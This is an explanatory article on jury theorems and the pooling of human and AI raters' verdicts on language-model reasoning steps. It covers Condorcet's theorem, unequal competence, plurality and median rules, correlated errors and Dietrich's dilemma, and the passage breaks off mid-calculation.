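# Jury theorems and majority approval of AI reasoning

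## How raters' verdicts on reasoning are collected and pooled

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about when a group's vote is likely to be correct. The first dates from 1785, and philosophers, economists and political scientists have since used such theorems to debate whether crowds are wise. The same question now arises for AI developers, who train and test their systems partly by asking many raters, both people and other AI models, whether a piece of reasoning is acceptable. They take the majority or the average as the verdict.

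When given a maths problem, a language model writes out its reasoning as a series of steps in ordinary text before its answer, much as a pupil shows their working. A rater reads the steps and either approves or objects.

### What raters see and what they answer

Studies differ in what they ask raters. In an early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed people a grade-school problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. A single mark was enough to label every step, because all steps before the marked one were treated as correct and the rest as incorrect.

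*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and three labels. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. Annotation software now has built-in support for both formats. Potato's documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, describes a first-error mode and a mode that rates every step separately, with an optional neutral button.

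Other researchers ask raters to judge the argument as a whole. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built *Multimodal RewardBench* to test AI judges. They gave experts solutions that ended in the right answer and asked for a yes or no on whether each solution, including its intermediate reasoning, was correct. For open-ended tasks such as describing an image, they asked whether each of two responses was correct and then which was better. The comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning because the better of two arguments can still be bad.

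AI raters receive the same sort of question in a written prompt. In *Step-KTO* (2025), for instance, the rater receives the problem, the correct solution and the model's attempt, and has to write a short comment on each step and label it "positive" or "negative".

### From many verdicts to one label

When several raters judge the same item, the simplest way to pool their verdicts is to take the majority. Yasunaga and colleagues had three experts judge each item and kept the yes-or-no verdict that at least two of them gave. For comparisons, they threw out items where all three experts gave different answers or the majority called a tie.

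Averaging raters' verdicts preserves how divided they were, and the choice of pooling rule can change the result a great deal. Uesato and colleagues had two raters judge each solution in their evaluation, then measured what share of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a bad step. For one model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, the same verdicts gave a figure of 7.9% if both raters had to object, 31.7% if one objection was enough, and 19.8% if the verdicts were averaged.

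Developers who need millions of verdicts cannot hold a vote on each item, so they fit a reward model: a model trained on raters' verdicts to predict approval, whose scores then serve to select or train another model's output. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, describe the two usual recipes. Where raters compared pairs, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each response a score *r* and sets

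P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose three of four raters prefer A. For that pair alone, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1, because the formula then gives 3/4. Where raters labelled steps, the model learns to output a probability for each label. If seven of ten raters approve a step, the best-fitting probability of approval is 0.7.

Fitting a reward model is therefore a form of averaging across raters. The model also averages across items that it represents similarly, so one person's verdict on a step and another person's verdict on a similar step count as votes on the same question. This differs from a jury, whose members all hear the same case.

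An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, usually after training on final answers. A process reward model scores each step, and these scores must then be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give about 0.60, while three give about 0.86. Li and colleagues object that this penalises long arguments even when every step is fine, so for an argument of *t* steps they take the *t*-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 in both cases. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the score of the lowest-scoring step.

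### Correct answers, sound arguments and acceptable ones

A verdict on reasoning might concern whether the final answer is correct, whether the argument is sound (its premises are true and every step follows), or whether the people who read the argument find it acceptable.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a correct answer reached by an unsound argument. The problem says that Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day, and asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model first calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. The argument is unsound because that premise is false. Whether it is acceptable depends on the rater, because one will reject it and another will infer the intended step and accept it.

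Yasunaga and colleagues had experts check knowledge and maths solutions that ended in the right answer, and had to discard about 40% of them because the reasoning had flaws. Training a model only on final answers does not fix the problem. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a model trained this way got about as many final answers wrong as one trained to imitate human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But raters found bad steps in 19.8% of its correct-answer solutions, against 11.4% for the other model.

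Instructions to raters are usually meant to measure soundness, but the resulting verdicts reflect a mixture of soundness and acceptability. Lightman and colleagues allow a positive or neutral label only if a reader can easily verify the step's computations, so a true step that follows from everything before it may be labeled negative because it is hard to check. *VersaPRM* (2025) classifies any step that takes extensive effort to verify as BAD. *Step-KTO* is too lenient instead, since its AI rater should mark a step negative only if it is clearly wrong and also blocks progress, which lets harmless falsehoods pass.

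Each of these choices may have good reasons behind it, such as not rewarding a step that nobody can check, but they mean that raters in different datasets vote on different questions. They can also make agreement look better than it is. Yasunaga and colleagues told their experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness then rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The experts agreed more because the question had become easier to agree on, which does not by itself show that they caught more errors.

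The evidence for step labels also has a gap. Lightman and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 100 solutions to recent exam problems, and graded the picks by final answer. The process reward model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, and the outcome reward model's 63.8%. Step labels clearly help to find right answers, but these scores don't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound. The only measure of that in these early studies is what raters thought.

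### How many people judge a step

Most steps in the first studies apparently received a label from only one rater. Uesato and colleagues had a second person label only 20% of their training solutions. They put more effort into choosing raters. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a qualification test, and the researchers later dropped the data of four of those 21 for disagreeing too often with others. Lightman and colleagues trained on about 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They admitted only raters who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. They also mixed further test questions into the raters' work, but discarded those labels before training. Neither team systematically trained its reward model on majority verdicts.

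Where Uesato and colleagues did collect two verdicts, the pattern is instructive. On training solutions, drawn from problems that the model tended to get wrong, raters agreed 92% of the time about where the first mistake was. On the evaluation solutions, all of which had correct final answers, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was correct throughout. That sounds nearly as good, but Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.915 to 0.34. Since

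κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

a kappa of 0.34 with 87% observed agreement implies chance agreement of about 80%. Most solutions passed, so two people approving at the usual rate without reading anything would have agreed four times out of five. The researchers' own explanation is that a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake behind it, whereas a bad step on the way to a right answer can be subtle. There was plain noise as well: one annotator failed a solution over a blank line, and the researchers would have passed it.

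Researchers, including Yasunaga and colleagues, still use panels of three for test sets. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people independently judge 1,019 records of AI agents operating computers. The team kept unanimous verdicts and sent split cases to two senior reviewers to discuss, rather than settling them by majority. The labelling took roughly 800 person-hours. The team used no new human labels for the accompanying training set of nearly 100,000 judgments.

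That division of labour fits a wider shift, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from human verdicts on each instance to reusable checkers and AI judges. The cheapest method collects no verdicts: a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step is labelled by how often the model succeeds. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), human reviewers upheld 404 of 450 labels made this way. However, the method strictly measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is correct, since a model can recover from a false step.

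A second method is to have an AI model label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports a hand check of such labels on 50 records of a model searching for and composing answers, which agreed with 84% of them. A further audit with frontier models gave a kappa of 0.82 for steps that state an answer, but only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, the kind that matters here. However, reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, and the criterion (whether a step adds "new useful information") is vague.

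*ScalePRM* (2025) comes closest to using a jury. An AI model verifies each step several times, and the pooled verdicts become the label, without an answer key. Other researchers avoid votes. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* takes its labels from symbolic rules of inference, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools.

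### Reasoning without an answer key

Many arguments come with neither an answer key nor a formal proof. Yang and colleagues give open-ended questions and complex interactions between an agent and its surroundings as cases where several outcomes may be valid and no exact check exists. For a legal argument or a policy analysis, raters' pooled approval may be the only available evidence that a method of reasoning is acceptable. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, add that judging the quality of reasoning is hard even for humans.

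The early results are an unreliable guide to cases where raters have no answer key, because the raters in those studies had help. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer, on the grounds that it can clear up a rater's misunderstandings. Without this help, a rater's competence, the probability that their verdict is right, could well be lower, but we can't tell from these studies how much lower.

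Jury theorems offer a way to reason about this, but they all assume that a right verdict exists independently of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind the theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) requires decisions to be "correctness-apt", that is, correct or incorrect by a standard outside the procedure. A final answer in mathematics easily meets this condition. So does soundness, as defined above, since a premise is true or false whatever the panel thinks of it. Acceptability is the doubtful case, because if "acceptable" only means that raters accept the argument, there is no standard outside the vote by which the verdict could be correct or incorrect.

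There are five views on the value of pooled approval. Supporters of counting votes use Condorcet's theorem to argue that a larger majority is more reliable if raters are right more often than not and err independently. Sceptics about large crowds reply that raters share evidence and are misled by the same things, so some chance of error remains however many people vote. Others would give more competent raters' votes more weight. Incentive theorists first ask whether raters have any reason to examine the item and report what they really think. The most sceptical view is that there is no independent fact for approval of reasoning to track, so a vote could record what people accept but not show that they are right.

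## The case for counting votes

According to the argument for counting votes, individual raters need only modest competence, because a developer can make up for it by hiring more of them. The argument rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. He used it to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part in it.

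### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose *n* raters vote on whether a step is sound, with *n* odd so that ties can't happen. The theorem has two premises:

- Independence: whether one rater is right tells nothing about whether another is right.
- Competence: every rater is right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than 1/2.

It concludes that a larger panel's majority is more likely to be right, and that this probability approaches 1 as the panel grows without limit.

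The probability itself comes from the binomial formula. There are C(n, k) ways to pick which *k* of the *n* raters are right, and each of them has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). The majority is right when *k* is at least (n + 1)/2, so

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), with *k* running from (n + 1)/2 to *n*.

If three raters judge independently and are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. The table shows how this probability changes with panel size. List and Goodin (2001) calculated the values for larger panels with individual accuracies of 0.6 and 0.51 in *Epistemic Democracy*, and the others follow from the same formula.

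| Raters | Each right with 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.247 |
| 51 | over 0.999 | 0.926 | 0.557 | 0.074 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.580 | 0.021 |

Adding raters improves the majority's accuracy very slowly when each rater is only slightly better than chance. If each is right 51% of the time, a majority vote of 1,001 raters is right only 73.7% of the time.

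The approach to 1 has a short proof. By the law of large numbers, the share of raters who are right settles ever closer to *p* as the panel grows. Since *p* lies above 1/2, the majority can only be wrong if that share misses *p* by at least p − 1/2, and the probability of a miss that large shrinks to zero. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on such misses, puts the probability of a wrong majority at no more than

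p(1 − p) / (n (p − 1/2)²).

At *p* = 0.6 the bound is 24/n, or about 0.24 for 101 raters. The true value is 0.021, so the bound is loose, but the proof only requires that it go to zero as n grows.

Mathematicians already knew the law of large numbers in Condorcet's day. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) therefore locates his new contribution in the other conclusion, the steady improvement with size. To see why it holds, add two raters to an odd panel. They can change the result only if the panel was one vote away from tipping. Either the majority was wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right, or it was right by one vote and both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the harmful case from that of the helpful one gives the gain:

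C(n, (n + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1).

When each rater's chance of being right, *p*, is above 1/2, adding two raters raises the majority's chance of being right, but each pair adds less than the one before. At *p* = 0.6, going from one rater to three raises the majority's chance by 0.048, and going from three to five raises it by another 0.035.

If *p* is below 1/2, the last factor is negative, and adding voters makes the majority steadily less accurate. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, state this case as part of the theorem and note that in the limit the majority is always wrong. Each entry in the table's 0.4 column is 1 minus the matching entry in the 0.6 column.

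The votes alone don't show which case applies. If 60% of a very large panel approve a step and 40% object, the theorem implies that the raters' average competence on that step is either 0.6 or 0.4. Goodin and a co-author, who make this point in the journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, consider it a considerable help to narrow competence to two values. But choosing between them requires evidence from outside the vote, for example from test items with known answers, like the 30 questions that Lightman and colleagues used to screen their raters.

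### What the size of the majority adds

Under Condorcet's premises, a lopsided vote is better evidence than a narrow one. If a step is as likely to be sound as flawed before anyone votes, the odds that the majority is right are

(p / (1 − p))^m,

where *m* is the margin, the number of votes for the winning side minus the number against. Grofman and colleagues include a version of this result under the name "Bigger is Better". Only the margin counts, whatever the size of the panel. With raters at 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to the power *m*. A 2–1 vote and a 6–5 vote both leave the majority right with probability 0.6, no better than asking one person, while an 11–0 vote gives almost 0.99.

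The 0.753 in the table for eleven raters is therefore an average over close and clear votes. A developer who keeps only the majority label can no longer tell which votes were close.

The assumption that sound and flawed steps are equally common also matters. Suppose that four steps in five are sound and that three raters, each right with probability 0.6, reject a step by 2–1. Before the vote, the odds that the step is sound are 4 to 1. The vote divides those odds by 1.5, so the step is still sound with probability 0.73. Condorcet's theorem still holds, because it concerns how often majorities are right overall. But when flaws are rare and raters are weak, a narrow vote to reject should not count for much.

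### Numbers in place of skill

How many weak raters does it take to replace a strong one? Grofman and colleagues give an approximate exchange rate. A panel of *N* raters with competence *p* performs about as well as a panel of N + y raters with the lower competence p − x if

y = N × 0.25x(2p − 1 − x) / (p(1 − p)(p − x − 0.5)²).

If each rater's competence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a panel has to be 13.5 times as large to be equally accurate. A majority of three raters at 0.8 is right about 90% of the time, and matching that takes about forty raters at 0.6. The larger panel is cheaper if its raters each cost a twentieth as much, but not if they each cost a fifth as much.

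The exchange rate treats each rater's competence as fixed, but competence also depends on how long a rater spends on the item, and time costs money. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, compared one person who uses a whole time budget with three people who each get a third of it. They assumed that competence starts at 1/2 and rises linearly with time. Under this assumption, the single person does better until the budget is so large that even a third of it makes a voter infallible. For example, if the full time would raise one rater's competence to 0.8, a third of it would raise each of three raters' competence only to 0.6, and their majority would be right with probability 0.648.

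This is a serious objection to splitting a fixed budget, though it depends heavily on the assumption that accuracy rises linearly with time. If a rater reaches 0.75 in the first twenty minutes and needs another forty to reach 0.8, the majority of three raters with twenty minutes each is right with probability 0.84, which is better than one rater with an hour. Arrhenius and Markström also point out that a group whose members learn from each other may improve faster than a person working alone. When raters check reasoning, the way accuracy rises with time presumably varies with the item. They see an arithmetic slip at once or not at all, but a missing case in a long proof may take the full hour to find, and three hurried readers could all miss it.

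*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the classic test of cheap labels against expert ones. It used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to collect labels from non-experts on five language tasks. The non-experts identified emotion in text, judged how similar two words are, worked out which sense of a word a sentence uses, decided which of two events came first, and judged whether one statement follows from another. The last task, called textual entailment, is the closest to rating reasoning. On all five tasks, the non-experts' labels agreed closely with those that experts had already supplied.

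That result did a lot to make paid crowds respectable in AI research, but it supports counting votes only on tasks like these, which any fluent reader can do. The typical labeller was plausibly well above chance on them, but that is harder to assume for a long mathematical argument, which takes more than fluency to judge. The study also used expert opinion as its standard, so it could not detect mistakes that experts and non-experts both make.

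### Raters of unequal competence

Condorcet assumed that everyone is equally competent. Raters differ in competence, but the result doesn't depend on that assumption. If raters are independent and their average competence stays above 1/2 by some fixed amount, the majority's accuracy still approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, even if many individual raters do worse than chance.

The average may even fall towards 1/2 as the panel grows, as long as it does so slowly enough. Under Arrhenius and Markström's condition, the average's lead over 1/2, multiplied by √n, must grow without bound. This is because the lead has to outgrow the chance variation in the share of right verdicts, which is roughly 1/(2√n), or 5 percentage points for 100 raters and half a point for 10,000.

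Variation in skill can make a majority more accurate. If three raters are each right with probability 0.7, their majority is right with probability 0.784. Raters with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average, but their majority is always right. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as a benefit of having weak raters on the panel. If one rater gets worse and the average stays fixed, others must get better, and the gain in accuracy comes from them.

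They also state that an unequal panel never does worse than an equal one with the same average, provided the average is above 1/2. This can fail for small panels. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three raters whose probabilities of being right are 1, 0.28 and 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the perfect rater needs at least one of the others to be right too, and usually neither is. By their calculation, equal competence is the worst case only once the average exceeds 1/2 by about 0.4/n, where n is the number of raters. An average above 0.529 is enough to make the majority right more often than wrong in a panel of any size. These small cases matter in practice because panels of three are common in AI labelling.

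Unequal competence is a bigger problem for the other conclusion, that bigger panels are better. Dietrich and Spiekermann call it the main threat to that claim. If three raters are each right with probability 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.896. Adding two raters at 0.7 raises this to 0.908, but adding two at 0.55 lowers it to 0.847, even though raters at 0.55 are still better than chance.

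Adding two raters to a panel can change its decision only when the existing vote is decided by a single vote. If the existing raters all have competence p, the panel is more often right by one vote than wrong by one, in the ratio p to 1 − p, so the newcomers have more chances to overturn a correct decision than to correct a wrong one. They improve the panel only if their own odds of being right exceed the square root of the existing raters' odds. Raters with a competence of 0.8 have odds of 4 to 1, so each newcomer needs odds better than 2 to 1, or a competence above 2/3.

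Adding a rater can lower a panel's accuracy even if that rater is more accurate than the panel's average member. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) give the example of three raters with accuracies of 0.5, 1 and 1, whose majority is always right. Adding a rater at 0.9, well above the panel's average of 0.83, lowers the panel's accuracy to 0.975, because four raters can tie and a coin toss settles ties. They also prove that if nobody on the panel is worse than a coin toss, adding someone more accurate than the panel's majority vote always helps.

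Accuracy can thus fall for a while as a panel adds weaker members, then recover as the panel grows larger, a pattern that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes in its review of the field. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the majority's accuracy can instead sink towards 1/2 if each new member's chance of being right is closer to 1/2 than the last member's and approaches 1/2 fast enough.

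The trouble arises when a developer starts with the best raters and then works down the list. Defenders of large panels have a good answer, which is to draw every panel at random from one pool. The raters on a panel of eleven are then no weaker on average than those on a panel of three, and Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that larger panels are again more reliable. Crowd platforms draw raters more or less this way. A separate proposal is to give more weight to the votes of raters known to be better.

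### More than two labels

Raters often choose among more than two labels. Lightman and colleagues offered three, and a rater asked to mark the first mistake in a ten-step solution has eleven possible answers, counting "no mistake". In such tasks, a competent rater may well be right less than half the time.

List and Goodin proved that this need not matter under the plurality rule, where the option with the most votes wins. Suppose that raters vote independently, with the same probabilities, and that each is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. Then the correct option is more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the panel grows. The limit again follows from the law of large numbers, because each option's share of the vote settles near the probability that a rater picks it, and that probability is highest for the correct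 option.

Suppose there are five options, and each rater has a 35% chance of choosing the correct one, a 20% chance of choosing one particular wrong option and a 15% chance of choosing each of the other three. The correct option gets more votes than any other option 51% of the time with 11 raters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101.

A narrow lead makes progress slow here too. If each rater picks the correct option with probability 0.34 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.33, the correct option wins outright among eleven raters only 27% of the time. This is worse than one rater alone, since List and Goodin count a tie for first place as a failure. Even 1,001 raters reach only 49%. Progress depends on how far the correct option leads its closest rival, which could be a problem when raters mark the first mistake. If a false assumption in step 3 produces an obviously absurd number in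 step 4, many raters may mark step 4, and the wrong step would then win the plurality.

### Averages and grades

The natural way to pool numerical estimates is to average them. The best-known example comes from the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, although he used the median, the middle value when the estimates are sorted. Visitors to a cattle fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was within 0.8% of the correct weight.

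Dietrich and Spiekermann state the corresponding theorem for averages. If estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct in expectation (unbiased), their average approaches the true value as the number of raters grows. Individual raters may be far off, but their overestimates and underestimates of the item in question must cancel out on average. Adding raters reduces the random scatter but not a shared bias. Suppose a solution deserves 6 out of 10 and raters give it 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean of 100 grades will typically lie within about 0.2 of 7, which is still about a full point too high.

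The theorem for averages requires unbiased estimates, so it is a poor fit for yes-or-no approval. If 1 means "sound" and 0 means "flawed", and each rater approves a sound step with probability 0.7, the average verdict approaches 0.7 as raters are added, although the correct value is 1. For the average to be unbiased, every rater would have to approve every sound step and reject every flawed one, and then one rater would be enough. An average approval of 0.7, which a reward model might learn from its raters, is a good estimate of how likely a rater is to approve the step. To judge whether the step is sound, the developer has to check whether the average is above or below 1/2. This is Condorcet's majority vote again, and it still requires raters who are right more often than not.

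Grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no obvious distances between them, so the median is a safer choice than the mean. The philosopher Michael Morreau proved a jury theorem for this case. In *Democracy without Enlightenment* (2020), Morreau argues that median grading can lead a poorly informed group to the truth where majority voting would mislead it. Dietrich and Spiekermann state the theorem using a rater's bias, defined as the difference between the probability of grading too high and the probability of grading too low. If grades are independent and identically distributed, and this bias is smaller than the probability of giving exactly the right grade, then the median becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and its probability of being right approaches one.

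Being unbiased is therefore a weaker requirement for medians than for averages. A little algebra shows that the condition holds exactly when a rater is less than 50% likely to grade too high and less than 50% likely to grade too low. The median can be too high only if more than half the panel grades too high, which is very unlikely in a large panel by the law of large numbers.

Suppose raters grade too high with probability 0.45, too low with probability 0.35 and correctly with probability 0.2. The bias is the difference between the first two, 0.1, which is less than the probability of a correct grade, so the theorem applies. The median grade is correct about 48% of the time with 11 raters and about 84% with 101. A group can therefore be reliable even if its members are usually wrong, as long as they err in both directions.

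The condition is hardest to meet at the ends of the scale. Raters cannot grade a flawless argument too high, so any error they make is too low, and the median is right only if they give the top grade more than half the time. The same holds for the worst arguments and the bottom grade. The best and worst arguments may be the ones a developer most wants to identify.

Grades can also mean different things to different raters, unlike guesses of an ox's weight in kilos. Morreau (2019), in *Supergrading*, observes that one reviewer's 4 may be another's 3. Pooling such grades mixes answers to different questions, as does pooling datasets with different instructions. Shared definitions and worked examples reduce the problem. Morreau also shows that a difference in standards can be informative if the developer knows about it. If one person calls an ox heavy from 500 kilos and another only from 1,000,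 together they can sort oxen into three classes using only the words "heavy" and "light". A strict rater and a lenient one could sort arguments the same way, with the arguments they disagree on forming the middle class.

### Disagreement among good raters

A panel that splits looks unreliable, and critics of pooled approval sometimes treat disagreement as evidence that the method has failed. Under Condorcet's premises, though, disagreement is what one should expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent and equally accurate advisers shows a visible split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. With *K* advisers who are each right with probability *p*, and with *q* = 1 − p, the probability is

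1 − q^(K − 1)(Kp + q) − p^(K − 1)(Kq + p).

The subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two of them dissent about 61% of the time, because they make two errors on average. Adding advisers makes a split even more likely, and in a very large panel the share of dissenters approaches 10%.

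For less accurate advisers, splits can be more common than correct majorities. Sasahara and colleagues show that this happens with enough advisers whenever *p* is below 0.8. It takes 14 advisers when *p* is 0.7 and six when *p* is 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to Yasunaga and colleagues' panels of three experts, which were initially unanimous on 61% of items. Three independent raters who are each right 85% of the time would be unanimous about that often, and their majority would be right 94% of the time. A majority vote can therefore be very reliable even when 39% of items have a dissenter. The 61% figure doesn't show that these experts were that accurate, since other combinations of skill and shared error would also produce it.

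If 14 advisers are each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes, but this falls to 0.845 after an 8–6 vote. It makes sense to trust a narrow verdict on a particular item less, but dissent alone doesn't show that the panel as a whole is untrustworthy. A panel that splits much less often than the formula predicts may be more worrying, because its members might be making the same mistakes.

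All of these calculations require the right value of *p*, and a rater's average score on a benchmark can be a poor substitute. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions on which advisers average 0.7. If every question has *p* = 0.7, a panel of 14 is right 94% of the time. If half the questions have *p* = 0.51 and the other half 0.89, it is right only 76% of the time. The panel is almost never wrong on the easy questions. The shortfall comes from the hard ones, where it is right only 53% of the time, barely more often than a single adviser.

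If a developer asks an AI model to judge the same reasoning step many times under fixed settings, the verdicts are independent draws from one distribution, so the binomial formula holds exactly for that step. But *p* is then the model's chance of being right about that one step. If the model misreads the step more often than not, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. The size of the majority can't reveal this problem, because it has the same distribution when *p* is 0.3 as when *p* is 0.7.

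## The case that large crowds stay fallible

If Condorcet's premises held for a whole country, its majorities would hardly ever be wrong about a yes-or-no question of fact. With 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) think that no electorate is that reliable, and they attribute the unrealistic result to the premise that votes are independent. They replace it with a premise that real voters could meet. Under the new premise, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but no group becomes infallible.

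### Why raters who never talk err together

A developer can keep raters apart so that they don't copy each other, but their mistakes may still coincide because the same things influence them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann call such an influence a common cause. In their example, a government asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to each other. If the banks' balance sheets look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give the same wrong answer. They will also go wrong together if they all rely on the same faulty theory, or if the weather gives them all a headache.

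Raters of AI reasoning all read the same text, including any misleading phrases, and follow the same instructions. Many also went through the same training. AI raters may share even more. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models often share training data, biases and prompt cues, so several of them can settle on the same wrong rationale.

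Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of being right on four items in five, but only a 20% chance on the rest, which are misleading. Overall, a rater is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If one rater gets a randomly chosen item wrong, the chance that the item is misleading rises from 20% to 50%, because half of all errors occur on misleading items. Any other rater's chance of being right on that item then falls from 68% to 50%. Condorcet's independence premise therefore fails, even though no rater has influenced another.

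Raters' mistakes can coincide even when no item is misleading, if flawed steps are harder to judge correctly than sound ones. Suppose half the steps are sound, and raters judge sound steps correctly with probability 0.9 and flawed ones with probability 0.6. If one rater is right, the step is more likely to be sound, which raises the next rater's chance of being right from 0.75 to 0.78.

### Holding the common causes fixed

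The remedy comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. According to his principle, events that tend to occur together without influencing each other have common causes, and they become independent once those causes are held fixed. In the example with misleading items, the only common cause is the kind of item. Each rater is right with probability 0.2 on misleading items and 0.8 on ordinary ones, whatever the other raters do, so the raters are independent within each group but not across the whole set.

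This is conditional independence, and it yields a conditional version of Condorcet's theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann write *x* for the facts held fixed. The premises are that, given any value of *x*, raters are independent and each has the same probability of being right, which is greater than 1/2. Condorcet's two conclusions then follow, because his theorem applies separately to the items with each value of *x*, and the overall probability that the majority is right is a weighted average of probabilities that all rise towards 1.

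Anyone who uses the theorem has to decide what to include in *x*. Most of the literature includes only the correct answer, which here means whether the step is sound. That accounts for flaws being harder to see than soundness, but not for a misleading phrase, a badly worded instruction or a hot room. Conditional independence is plausible only if *x* covers every, or nearly every, influence that reaches more than one rater.

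### Dietrich's dilemma

Dietrich (2008) explains in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that including that much creates a new problem. The conditional theorem requires raters to be right more often than not for every value of *x*, but once *x* covers all the shared circumstances of an item, some of its values describe misleading items. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage. A juror will rarely get that case right, and perhaps only by not paying attention. Competence on the case is therefore below 1/2, and the theorem doesn't apply.

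Including less in *x* restores competence. Across all criminal cases, or all reasoning steps, raters are presumably right more often than not, because misleading evidence is the exception. But the evidence then misleads on some items and not on others, so raters' errors coincide again. Dietrich supposes that alternative 1 is correct and that 99 of the first 100 voters choose 0. Anyone who learns this will suspect that something has misled them, and will expect the remaining voter to choose 0 too. If the votes were independent, the 99 votes would not change that expectation.

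One can therefore defend the competence premise or the independence premise, but not both at once. Dietrich argues that people overlook this because they think of a large class of cases when they justify competence and of one particular case when they justify independence.

A developer would struggle to avoid the dilemma by identifying the misleading items and setting them aside. Dietrich argues that one can hardly know that evidence is misleading without knowing the correct answer, which the panel was supposed to find.

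That seems right for a single item but too pessimistic about types of items. A developer could test raters on items with known answers and might find that they often miss, say, a possible division by zero. The developer could then have such steps checked in another way.

Another reply is that systematic incompetence can't last, because raters who notice they are wrong more often than right can reverse every verdict. This supports competence on average, but not on misleading items, where raters would have to know which verdicts to reverse.

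### A theorem that allows for misleading items

Dietrich and Spiekermann's way out is to stop requiring competence on every item. Their "competence-sensitive" jury theorem keeps conditional independence, with the common causes in *x*, and adds a premise that they call tendency to competence. It has two parts:

- On any given item, all raters are equally competent, though their competence may differ from item to item.
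- For every ε > 0, competence is at least as likely to be 1/2 + ε as 1/2 − ε.

So a competence of 0.8 must be at least as common as one of 0.2, a competence of 0.6 at least as common as one of 0.4, and so on. Under these premises, adding raters to an odd panel (two at a time) never makes its majority less reliable, and the majority's probability of being right approaches

P(competence > 1/2) + ½ × P(competence = 1/2).

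The limit follows from the law of large numbers. A very large panel is almost always right on items where competence is above 1/2, almost always wrong where it is below, and right half the time where it is exactly 1/2.

The running example shows why accuracy rises on the way there. Let P be the probability that a panel's majority is right on an ordinary item, where competence is 0.8. On a misleading item, where competence is 0.2, the majority is right with probability 1 − P, by symmetry. Overall it is right with probability

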